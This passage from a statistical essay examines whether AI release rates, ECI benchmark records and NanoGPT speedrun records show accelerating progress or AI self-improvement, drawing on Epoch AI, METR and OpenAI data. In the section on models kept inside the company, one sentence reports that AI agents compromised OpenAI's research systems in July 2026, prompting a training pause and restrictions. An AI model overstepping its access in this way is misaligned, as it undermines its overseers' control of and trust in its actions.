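Continuing the 2025 rate does best on the ten-company list, and the trend does best on the seven-company list. Both models easily beat a constant rate since 2023, although neither includes triggering. A Hawkes model would probably beat the constant rate too, because its rate depends on recent releases and so rises when releases become more frequent for any reason. Beating a constant rate is therefore not evidence of triggering, and a Hawkes model has to beat models that also let the rate change.

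A minimum procedure would be:

1. Fix the counting rule and the companies, merge each developer's launches within the chosen number of days, and set aside at least the last year of data.
2. Fit a constant rate, a log-linear trend and a trend with seasonal terms to the earlier data. Then fit each of them again with triggering added.
3. Include one model without triggering that updates its rate as new releases arrive, such as an average over the past six months. Otherwise only the Hawkes models can adapt during the test period.
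4. Score every model by its log-likelihood on the later dates. Compare each Hawkes model with the version that has the same baseline but no triggering.
5. Simulate at least 1,000 lists from the best model without triggering. Round the times to whole days, apply the same merging rule, and fit the Hawkes model to each list. The p-value is the share of simulated lists whose estimate of n is at least as high as the real one.
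6. Simulate from the fitted Hawkes model in the same way, and count how often the procedure detects the triggering. If it usually fails, the data can't settle the question.
7. Repeat the fit with memory times from a week to a year, with different random hours for rivals' same-day launches, and without each company in turn.

If a Hawkes model passes all of these checks, it supports the claim that recent releases help predict the next ones beyond what trend and season explain. An unobserved signal that reaches companies at different speeds could still explain this pattern. Ruling that out requires evidence from outside the list of releases, such as internal schedules showing that a company changed its plans after a rival's launch.

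## Are benchmark and efficiency records falling faster?

Counting only records, meaning results that beat every earlier one on a given measure, excludes most of the minor versions and cheap variants that inflate release counts. But if nothing about the attempts changes, records become rarer over time while releases keep coming at the same rate. Even a steady flow of records therefore means that something about the attempts, such as their number or quality, is increasing.

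### How often luck alone sets a record

Suppose n attempts are equally good and differ only by luck. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the last one is a record is 1/n. As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains, this holds whatever the distribution of results, and for lowest values as well as highest. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

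which comes to 2.9 records in 10 attempts, 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000.

The waits between records lengthen in proportion to the number of attempts already made. After n attempts, the next n have an even chance of including no record. When a record comes late in the series, the previous one came, on average, about halfway through the attempts up to that point, but the average wait for the next one is infinite.

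The ECI has far more records than this. An analysis by Epoch AI in July 2026 covered 168 models released since January 2023. If the models had been equally good, they would have produced about 5.7 records by chance, counting the first model as one. There have been 17 since GPT-4 alone.

### More attempts or better models?

One reason for frequent records is a growing number of attempts. In 1975 Yang proposed a model of this kind for sport, according to *Records in stochastic processes* (2012). A larger population of athletes sets more records even if the typical athlete never improves. Each new attempt has a chance of one in the number of attempts so far, so

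records per year = attempts per year / attempts so far

If attempts grow exponentially, both numbers on the right grow at the same rate, so the record rate is constant at ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth as a fraction. The waits between records are exponentially distributed, as *On the records* (2017) notes, so a constant-rate Poisson process is a natural reference model for record dates too.

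Yang estimated that the population that Olympic athletes come from grew by about 8 per cent between Games. That growth would produce a record in a given event about once every 13 or 14 Games (own calculation). Yang concluded that population growth couldn't explain how often Olympic records fell.

AI releases on the seven-company list grew by about 82 per cent a year, which by the same reasoning would alone give 0.6 records a year. The ECI has had about 6.4 a year since early 2024. For luck alone to produce that many, the number of attempts would have to grow almost 600-fold every year (own calculations). Companies make many attempts that never become releases, but growth on that scale isn't plausible.

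The better explanation is that models improve. In the model that Ballerini and Resnick proposed, the result of attempt number n is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

where c is the improvement from one attempt to the next and Yₙ is random scatter. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010) describe how a model of this type accounts for record temperatures at European and American weather stations, where the warming trend is small compared with the daily variation. For one convenient distribution of the scatter, called the Gumbel distribution, Krug gives the long-run probability that an attempt sets a record as

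1 − e^(−c/b)

where b measures the size of the scatter.

If the trend per year is fixed, more releases a year mean a smaller improvement from one release to the next. The table assumes a trend of 14 ECI points a year, the rate Epoch AI fitted to the frontier since September 2024, and b = 2 points.

| Releases a year | Chance that a release is a record | Records a year | Average step in points |
|---|---|---|---|
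| 5 | 75% | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 30% | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 16% | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 8% | 6.7 | 2.1 |

*Own calculation from Krug's formula.*

If more models are released but they improve no faster, records become more frequent and each one is a smaller step. The number of records has a limit, which here is seven a year. Going from 20 releases a year to 40 adds only 9 per cent more records, whereas doubling the rate of improvement at 20 releases a year adds 70 per cent. When releases are already frequent, the record rate therefore depends more on how fast models improve than on how many come out.

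### The record dates on the ECI

Epoch AI's table, downloaded on 1 September 2026, has 17 records after GPT-4.

| Date | Model | ECI | Step | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
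| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 96 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 104 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 56 |
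| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | at least 84 |

*Scores and dates from Epoch AI's table; steps and days are own calculations from unrounded scores.*

Laplace's test gives a z of 1.76 for the 17 records between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026. The one-sided p-value is 0.04, which would usually count as evidence that records are coming faster. But the apparent acceleration comes almost entirely from how long GPT-4 held the record before Claude 3 Opus broke it. When the window starts at Claude 3 Opus instead, the remaining 16 dates give a z of 0.11 (own calculations).

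Dropping the longest gap after seeing it isn't quite fair, because this removes evidence of a rise along with the noise. If 17 records arrived at a constant rate, a gap as long as GPT-4's would appear somewhere in the window about 7 per cent of the time, but at the start only 0.4 per cent of the time (own calculation). The record rate probably rose once, when other models caught up with GPT-4. The dates show no sign of a further rise after that, but they can't rule one out, because the 95 per cent interval for the growth of the record rate across the 16 later records runs from a fall of 47 per cent a year to a doubling (own calculation).

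Even GPT-4's lead depends on a difference of 0.2 points. A GPT-4 Turbo model that Epoch AI dates to 25 January 2024 scored 125.98, just below GPT-4. If it had scored slightly above GPT-4, it would have set an extra record and the z for the whole period would have fallen to 1.5.

The number of records is also a poor measure of the size of progress. Four records were set between January and August in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over those months, the best score rose by 3.8 points in 2024, nearly twice as much in 2025 (7.3 points) and 7.4 points in 2026 (own calculation). The number of records also stayed the same in 2026 although the number of releases in Epoch AI's table, counted once per developer per day, rose by half.

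### Extending the series to November

At least three more records followed. Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, covered Claude Fable 5.1 in its issue for 31 August to 1 September. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, according to the review *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*. Both models set records by the scores in Lee's ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and scored 174 in that month's *Epoch Brief*, which by then had Astra at 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on 17 November, and the difference is too small to tell whether it set a record.

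The gaps between records since Claude 3 Opus are fairly regular, with a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. One likely reason is that OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records in Epoch AI's table, so the dates partly reflect one company's schedule. Regular gaps make Laplace's test too conservative, so the last column shows z divided by the CV.

| Series | z from GPT-4 | z from Claude 3 Opus | Corrected z from Claude 3 Opus |
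|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 September | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| To 30 November, without GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| To 30 November, with GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

*Own calculation, dating Fable 5.1 to 1 September and GPT-6 Astra to 3 September.*

The last corrected value has a p-value of 0.05, so the evidence for a recent rise in the record rate is borderline if the tie counts as a record and weak if it doesn't. Drawing conclusions from the latest few dates is also risky, as the two records in the first days of September show. Fable 5 had led for 84 days, a long time by recent standards, and Fable 5.1 then led for about two days.

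### Time at the top

People often describe the same data by how long each model stays in first place. Epoch AI reports that since GPT-4, the median stay has been about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that competition has become much fiercer and that jumps now come faster but are smaller.

GPT-4 led for 352 days, while later leads have typically lasted about seven weeks and haven't become shorter over time. After GPT-4, the first eight completed leads in the table have a median of 47.5 days and the next eight a median of 48. The averages are 58 and 46 days, because three long leads in the second half of 2024 raised the first average (own calculations). Gains per record have become smaller only compared with those of o1-mini and o1, which were over six points each. The four records before them gained about one point on average, and those since have gained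 1.8.

Smith reports in the news site Aigazine that the average model now holds first place for about 35 days on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It then leaves the top five within five months and the top ten in about seven. Smith expects even shorter stays in 2026. The 35-day average is shorter than the median of seven weeks, but neither figure shows whether there is a trend.

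The two rankings also differ in that LMArena's scores reflect voters' preferences, while the ECI combines results on set tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies had better access to LMArena than others, which let them tune their models to it, and that the silent removal of models made the rankings unreliable. A company that privately tests several versions and publishes only the best also makes more attempts than the public list shows. By the reasoning behind Yang's model, those hidden attempts produce extra records even without better methods.

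The top-ranked model isn't always available to the public, either. The dispute over US export controls kept the public from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks of its 84 days in first place.

### Records smaller than the measurement error

Four of the 17 steps in Epoch AI's table are under one point: Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5. The 90 per cent interval around a recent model's score is typically four to six points wide. Epoch AI says it treats any increase as a change at the top, even when the difference is within the error.

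Epoch AI's recalculation of all ECI scores has reordered Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, although neither model changed. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0 in the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7.

If Fable 5 hadn't counted as a record, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for 131 days, until Fable 5.1. That would have been the longest lead since GPT-4's. Whether the longest recent lead was in 2024 or 2026 therefore depends on a difference of less than a point. If the errors in the two September scores were independent, the probability that Fable 5 is the better model would be about 61 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for the three-point step from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (own calculations). The errors are partly shared, so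 the true probabilities may be higher.

Some small records also arise because a company sells several versions of a model. OpenAI sells its Pro versions separately at a higher price. Excluding them would remove o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro from the list of records. It would also raise Fable 5's improvement on the previous record from 0.8 points to 3.8, because the comparison would be with the ordinary GPT-5.5 (own calculation).

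Requiring a minimum improvement removes most of these problems. Mathematicians use the term δ-record for a value that beats the previous best by at least a set amount, and *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (2020) studies δ-records in series with a rising trend. The recount below uses a slightly different rule. It measures improvement from the last model counted, so several small improvements can add up to one event.

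| Minimum step in ECI points | Events after GPT-4 | z from GPT-4 | z from the first event after GPT-4 | Average later gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 52 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 62 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 89 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 96 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 147 |

*Own calculation from Epoch AI's table, to 1 September 2026.*

Under every rule, there is some sign of a rise from GPT-4 onwards and almost none after the next event. The exact dates still depend on the threshold. For example, GPT-5 was 2.94 points above o3, just short of a three-point threshold, so the next event under that threshold is GPT-5 Pro, two months later.

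Tunguz did a similar count on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index. Steps of three points or more came a median of about 3.5 months apart, close to the average of 96 days for three-point steps on the ECI. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because a point on one index isn't equivalent to a point on the other. His data also cover only nine and a half months, which is long enough for only two complete gaps of that length.

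His comparison of large steps with all releases is more useful. At about 20 releases a month, there was roughly one large step for every 70 releases (own calculation). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released eight days after Gemini 4 Carbon, was a smaller step. Artificial Analysis reported that it was only slightly more intelligent and cost about 17 per cent less per task.

### Efficiency records in the NanoGPT speedrun

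Efficiency records measure how cheaply or quickly people can reach a fixed result. The best-documented series is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. According to the contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a model until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By 26 January 2025, 20 new records had cut the time to 2.93 minutes.

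The page gives a date for every record. From 28 May 2024 to 1 February 2025, when the organisers changed the timing rules, Laplace's test gives a z of 2.9, very strong evidence of a rising rate. But there was only one record in the first four months, on 6 June, and the next came on 4 October. If the window opens on that October record, z is −0.9 (own calculations). As with GPT-4, the acceleration comes entirely from one long early gap, in this case probably because few people had joined the contest yet.

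METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the series had grown to 77 records by March 2026, including the 45-minute baseline, with a record time of 1.43 minutes.

| | 28 May 2024 to 1 Feb 2025 | 1 Feb 2025 to 31 Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New records | 20 | 56 |
| Records a month | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Training time in minutes | 45 to 2.93 | 3.00 to 1.43 |
| Average cut per record | 12.8% | 1.3% |
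| Time needed to halve the training time | 2 months | 13 months |

*Own calculation from the contest's page and METR's totals.*

The record rate rose by 65 per cent. The conditional test for two periods gives z = 1.9 and p = 0.03, but records come in bursts, and correcting for the uneven monthly counts in the first period reduces z to 1.2 (own calculation). Progress slowed to about a sixth of its earlier pace because each record now cuts the time by much less, so counting only records would give the false impression that efficiency research had sped up.

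The second period wasn't steady either. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds within three months.

METR's classification of the records helps to explain the slowdown. Most of the first 20 used or adapted existing techniques, such as a new release of the PyTorch software, or FlexAttention, a newly published tool that gave a 30 per cent speed-up. Only one of those 20, an optimisation method called Muon, was an original invention, compared with a third of the later records. Over the whole contest, ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, while original inventions made it only 1.6 times faster. The early records came quickly largely because the contestants were catching up with known methods, and the pace was bound to slow once they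 had used most of them.

### Rules and participants

Rule changes can affect times as much as a new record does. On 1 February 2025 the organisers began timing ten previously untimed training steps and banned a setting that saved about three seconds a run but needed about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Under the new rules, the existing record went from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes. Comparing times across the change without adjusting for this 2.2 per cent increase would hide more progress than a later record made on average.

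The count also depends on which entries the rules allow. On 20 January 2025 one contestant reached 2.77 minutes by changing how the text was divided into pieces. The organisers left the result out of the official series because the rules fix the training text. If they had accepted it, the official record of 2.93 minutes, set six days later, wouldn't have been a record.

Participation grew too. The contest's page names 11 contributors to the first 21 entries, including the baseline, and METR counted 36 by March 2026. More contributors make more attempts, so records fall more often even if nobody's methods improve. Correcting for this would require the number of failed attempts, which the record table doesn't include. *On the records* notes that such gaps in the data make it hard to tell in practice whether a rising average or a wider spread of results is producing the records.

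AI agents could increase the number of attempts much faster than new contestants do. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR classed all four as shallow or moderate improvements but noted that recent human records were similar. Wang (2026) reported in June that the AI company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

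Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is unusual in giving the number of attempts. Over two weeks, two coding agents made about 10,000 runs on a track of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They lowered the record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If people had previously made M equally good attempts, 10,000 more would have beaten the record by luck with probability 10,000 / (10,000 + M). That is 91 per cent if M is 1,000 and 50 per cent if M is 10,000 (own calculation). The agents probably did better than luck, since each beat the human baseline and set new records in every session, but a record after 10,000 attempts is still weaker evidence of skill than one after ten.

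The contest also covers only a small part of AI research. The model is tiny by current standards, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that the speedrun doesn't capture improvements that depend on scale and that contestants can exploit quirks of the benchmark. Some results do carry over to large models. According to METR, Muon was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

### How far apart to set the milestones

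Analysts sometimes count milestones instead of records, such as the first model to complete tasks of one hour, two hours and three hours. The spacing of such milestones can create an acceleration by itself. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a constant pace, the time from length A to length B is

doubling time × log₂(B / A)

With a doubling time of four months, whole-hour milestones come ever closer together:

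| Milestone | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 4.0 |
| 2 to 3 hours | 2.3 |
| 3 to 4 hours | 1.7 |
| 4 to 5 hours | 1.3 |
| 5 to 6 hours | 1.1 |

*Own calculation.*

The growth rate is constant, but each extra hour is a smaller percentage of the length already reached. Laplace's test can't correct for this. It gives a z of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.04 for the milestones from two to eight hours, in a window that starts at one hour and ends at nine (own calculation).

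For a quantity that falls, the error is the opposite, and steady progress looks like a slowdown. If training time halves every 13 months, going from five minutes to four takes 4.2 months, but going from two minutes to one takes the full 13. Benchmark scores have a similar problem near their maximum. If models gained 14 ECI points a year, their WeirdML scores would take 4.3 months to rise from 50 to 60 per cent and 8.7 months to rise from 80 to 90 per cent (own calculations from Epoch AI's formula). Someone who dated every ten-point gain on the benchmark would see a slowdown, even though progress on the index was constant.

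Spacing milestones at equal ratios avoids the problem for anything that grows or shrinks by a constant percentage. In the example above, models reach task lengths of one, two, four and eight hours at four-month intervals. On the ECI, milestones spaced an equal number of points apart serve the same purpose. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests.

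The natural milestones for the speedrun are halvings of the original 45 minutes. Contestants reached the first on 11 October 2024, after 136 days. The second took another 23 days and the third another 16. The fourth came in the second half of 2025, at least seven months later, and the fifth between the end of March and early June 2026. The halvings therefore came in a burst in autumn 2024 and much more slowly afterwards, even though the number of records a month went up.

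## Would a rising release rate show that AI is speeding up its own development?

Mollick's post of 19 June 2026 treats faster releases as a sign that AI is improving itself. With its unstated step written out, the argument is:

1. AI can help build better AI, even if only in a limited way.
2. Companies that get this help should release models and products more often.
3. The companies with the best AI get the most help.
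4. Anthropic and OpenAI are releasing faster, and other companies aren't.

The conclusion is that self-improvement has probably begun. Eleven days later, Mollick (2026) added in *The twilight of the chatbots* that better models from the leading American labs were coming out "more quickly than ever".

The fourth premise is shaky because the counts for single companies are too small to separate Anthropic and OpenAI from the rest. Even if it's true, a rise in releases supports the conclusion only if the rise would be less likely without self-improvement. Suppose the rise has a 90 per cent chance if AI is speeding up its own development and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't, because budgets and competition are growing anyway. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their probability that AI is speeding up its development only to 56 per cent. If other causes had just a 10 per cent chance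 of producing the rise, that probability should go up to 90 per cent (own calculation with invented figures). The argument therefore depends mostly on how well other causes explain the rise.

SwiftAlerts suggests that each release might help produce the next, because Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write training and testing software for the next Claude, and OpenAI's use Codex in the same way. The model itself doesn't change between versions. SwiftAlerts calls this a much weaker claim than "self-improving AI", and accepts that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same chart.

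### How much does AI help?

The first premise is the best supported. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The announcement includes no estimate of how much sooner this made the model ready.

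OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025. However, OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

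METR (2026) found that recent models speed up software developers, while models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR no longer considers its trial method reliable, so the size of the current effect is uncertain.

Even a large saving of labour may have a small effect on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for some uncertainty in how much faster algorithms must improve, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold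 increase in effective labour.

For the same reason, release counts can't test for self-improvement that happens "in a very limited way", as Mollick puts it. If AI makes researchers 50 per cent more productive, algorithms improve 22 per cent faster and overall progress speeds up by 11 to 15 per cent. Detecting a speed-up of that size in releases with 80 per cent power would take well over 1,000 releases (own calculations).

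### What else could raise the release rate?

Several ordinary causes would also produce more releases, and each one predicts something that self-improvement doesn't.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over self-improvement |
|---|---|
| More money and staff | Progress per researcher and per unit of computing power stays level |
| Smaller increments | The average gain per release falls as fast as the release rate rises |
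| Product strategy | Models wait less time between the end of training and release, but take as long as before to develop |
| Competition | Companies with weaker AI speed up as well, and launches slow down when a rival drops out |

These explanations can all be partly true. The first is hard to separate from AI help because, as Cotra points out, each improvement takes more work to find than the last. A company could therefore need AI's help just to keep its progress per researcher steady.

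SwiftAlerts counts cheaper training as another sign of the loop. Its example is FlashAttention-4, software that reached 71 per cent utilisation of NVIDIA's B200 chips in March 2026. But cheaper training would let any company release more often, whether or not AI had helped to write the software.

There is a little public evidence on competition. In the eight weeks after Mollick's post, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released about three times as often as before, while Anthropic and OpenAI roughly kept their pace. We would expect this pattern from competition, but the comparison rests on only nine releases. Companies rarely publish the budgets, staff numbers and training completion dates needed to test the explanations based on money and product strategy. The explanation based on smaller increments is the easiest to check from outside.

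### More records or bigger ones?

A company that develops models faster can use the time it saves to release more often or to make each release better. Counting releases captures only the first. For the best score on the ECI, the two combine as

progress per year = records per year × average gain per record

Epoch AI's table has 12 records after o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Splitting them into two groups of six gives:

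| Period | Records | Days | Records a year | Average gain in points | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 to 7 Oct 2025 | 6 | 390 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| 7 Oct 2025 to 9 Jun 2026 | 6 | 245 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 18.2 |

*Own calculation from Epoch AI's table.*

Records came 59 per cent more often in the second period, and the average gain was 11 per cent smaller, so progress was 42 per cent faster. Taken at face value, these figures mean that smaller gains explain only a small part of the rise in the record rate.

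Twelve events are too few to show that anything changed. If records followed a constant-rate Poisson process, there would be a 22 per cent chance of the second six coming at least this much faster than the first six. A Poisson model also gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.5 to 5.2 for the ratio of the two rates. The real gaps are more regular than a Poisson process would typically produce, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Of the 924 ways to divide the 12 gaps into two groups of six, 54 give a difference at least this large, a p-value of 0.06. All 54 put the two longest gaps, of 96 and 104 days, in the first group, so the result depends heavily on the release dates of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (own calculations).

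The end date matters just as much. The second period ends on the day of a record, and the next record came 84 days later. Extending the period to 1 September, just before the next record is counted, lowers the pace from 18.2 points a year to 13.5, close to the first period's 12.8. Measurement error also makes the pace uncertain. If the errors in the scores of GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are independent, the 90 per cent range for the second period's pace is about 13 to 24 points a year, even with the dates fixed (own calculations).

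### Epoch AI's test for faster progress

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration in capability itself, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that models complete half the time), an index built from mathematics benchmarks and another built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. It started with the early data, scored each curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and refitted the curves, repeating this for each new observation.

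Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The test had little power on the fourth, WeirdML V2. Across the other three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some other curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

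More frequent releases can make progress look faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

1. Only models that set a record on release.
2. Only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
3. The best score so far on each day, which stays flat until the next record.
4. The same daily series, but with a straight line drawn from each record to the next.

The fourth way addresses the problem most directly. Suppose the best achievable score rises steadily by 14 points a year, and companies release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. If the record is treated as flat between releases, it is on average 3.5 points behind the achievable score in the first year but only 0.6 points behind in the second. The yearly average record therefore rises by 16.9 points instead of 14, which looks like a 21 per cent acceleration. Drawing straight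 lines between the records removes the effect, because in this example the lines follow the true trend exactly (own calculation).

Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four versions, so the acceleration wasn't just a result of more frequent releases. But it may be narrower than it looks, because the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

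The timing doesn't fit self-improvement well either. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, almost two years before GPT-5.3-Codex. AI agents could do little research then, and the new way of training reasoning models is enough to explain the acceleration. Benchmark progress can therefore speed up sharply with hardly any help from AI.

### Has the faster trend sped up again?

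Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should have curved upwards, but no curve was visible by June, the date of the last record in the fit.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on 9 November. The trend predicted about 168 for that week, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next record, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 on 12 November.

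The comparison is slightly unfair because Epoch AI has since recalculated the index. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, rose from 166 in an earlier ranking to 169 in November. If the recalculation also added three points to Fable 5.2's score, that score would be 171 on the earlier scale, well inside the range.

There were three records in the 153 days from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or 7.2 a year, down from 8.9 a year before Fable 5. The average gain rose from 2.0 points to 3.8, or to 2.8 after subtracting the three points (own calculations). If progress did speed up in the second half of 2026, the speedup came from larger gains per record, and counting only records would have shown a slowdown.

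### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also develop faster while its releases slow down. If each day of development adds d days to the delay before release, then

release rate = completion rate / (1 + d)

Suppose a company goes from finishing 12 models a year to finishing 14.4, while safety tests and government reviews lengthen the delay before release by three months over the year, so that d is 0.25. Its release rate falls from 12 a year to 11.5, although it is building models 20 per cent faster (own calculation). Anthropic's delay in giving the public a version of Claude Mythos is a real example.

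Restricting one model needn't slow the rest of a company's research. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research systems, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

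The most direct evidence about unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

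Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described this as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly. The figure measures points gained per year, so it doesn't mean Anthropic releases twice as many models.

Including unreleased models changes the estimated speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and that adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean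 that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less information than separate models would.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A rival explanation uses only public scores. In a comment written after METR's report, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first speed-up, so the second could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic later. A one-off gain would leave Anthropic's new slope constant, whereas growing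 help from AI should keep making it steeper. METR's data cover only about a year since the change, which is a short time for telling a constant slope from a rising one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that this explanation doesn't make future self-improvement less plausible. If human researchers doubled the pace without much AI help, then research effort produces more progress than people thought, so AI that supplied more of that effort could have a larger effect.

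### Evidence from pretraining loss

Researchers can also track progress through a model's pretraining loss, without counting releases. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The NanoGPT speedrun uses the same kind of measure. A company can measure the loss of a model it never releases.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text grew by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent after it (own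 calculation).

Splitting models into more versions can't create this change, because a minor version built on the same base model has the same loss. Release dates still affect the result, because the chart plots each model at its release date, so a change in release delays would alter the slopes. The break date also came from fitting the data, which tends to exaggerate the difference between the periods before and after it.

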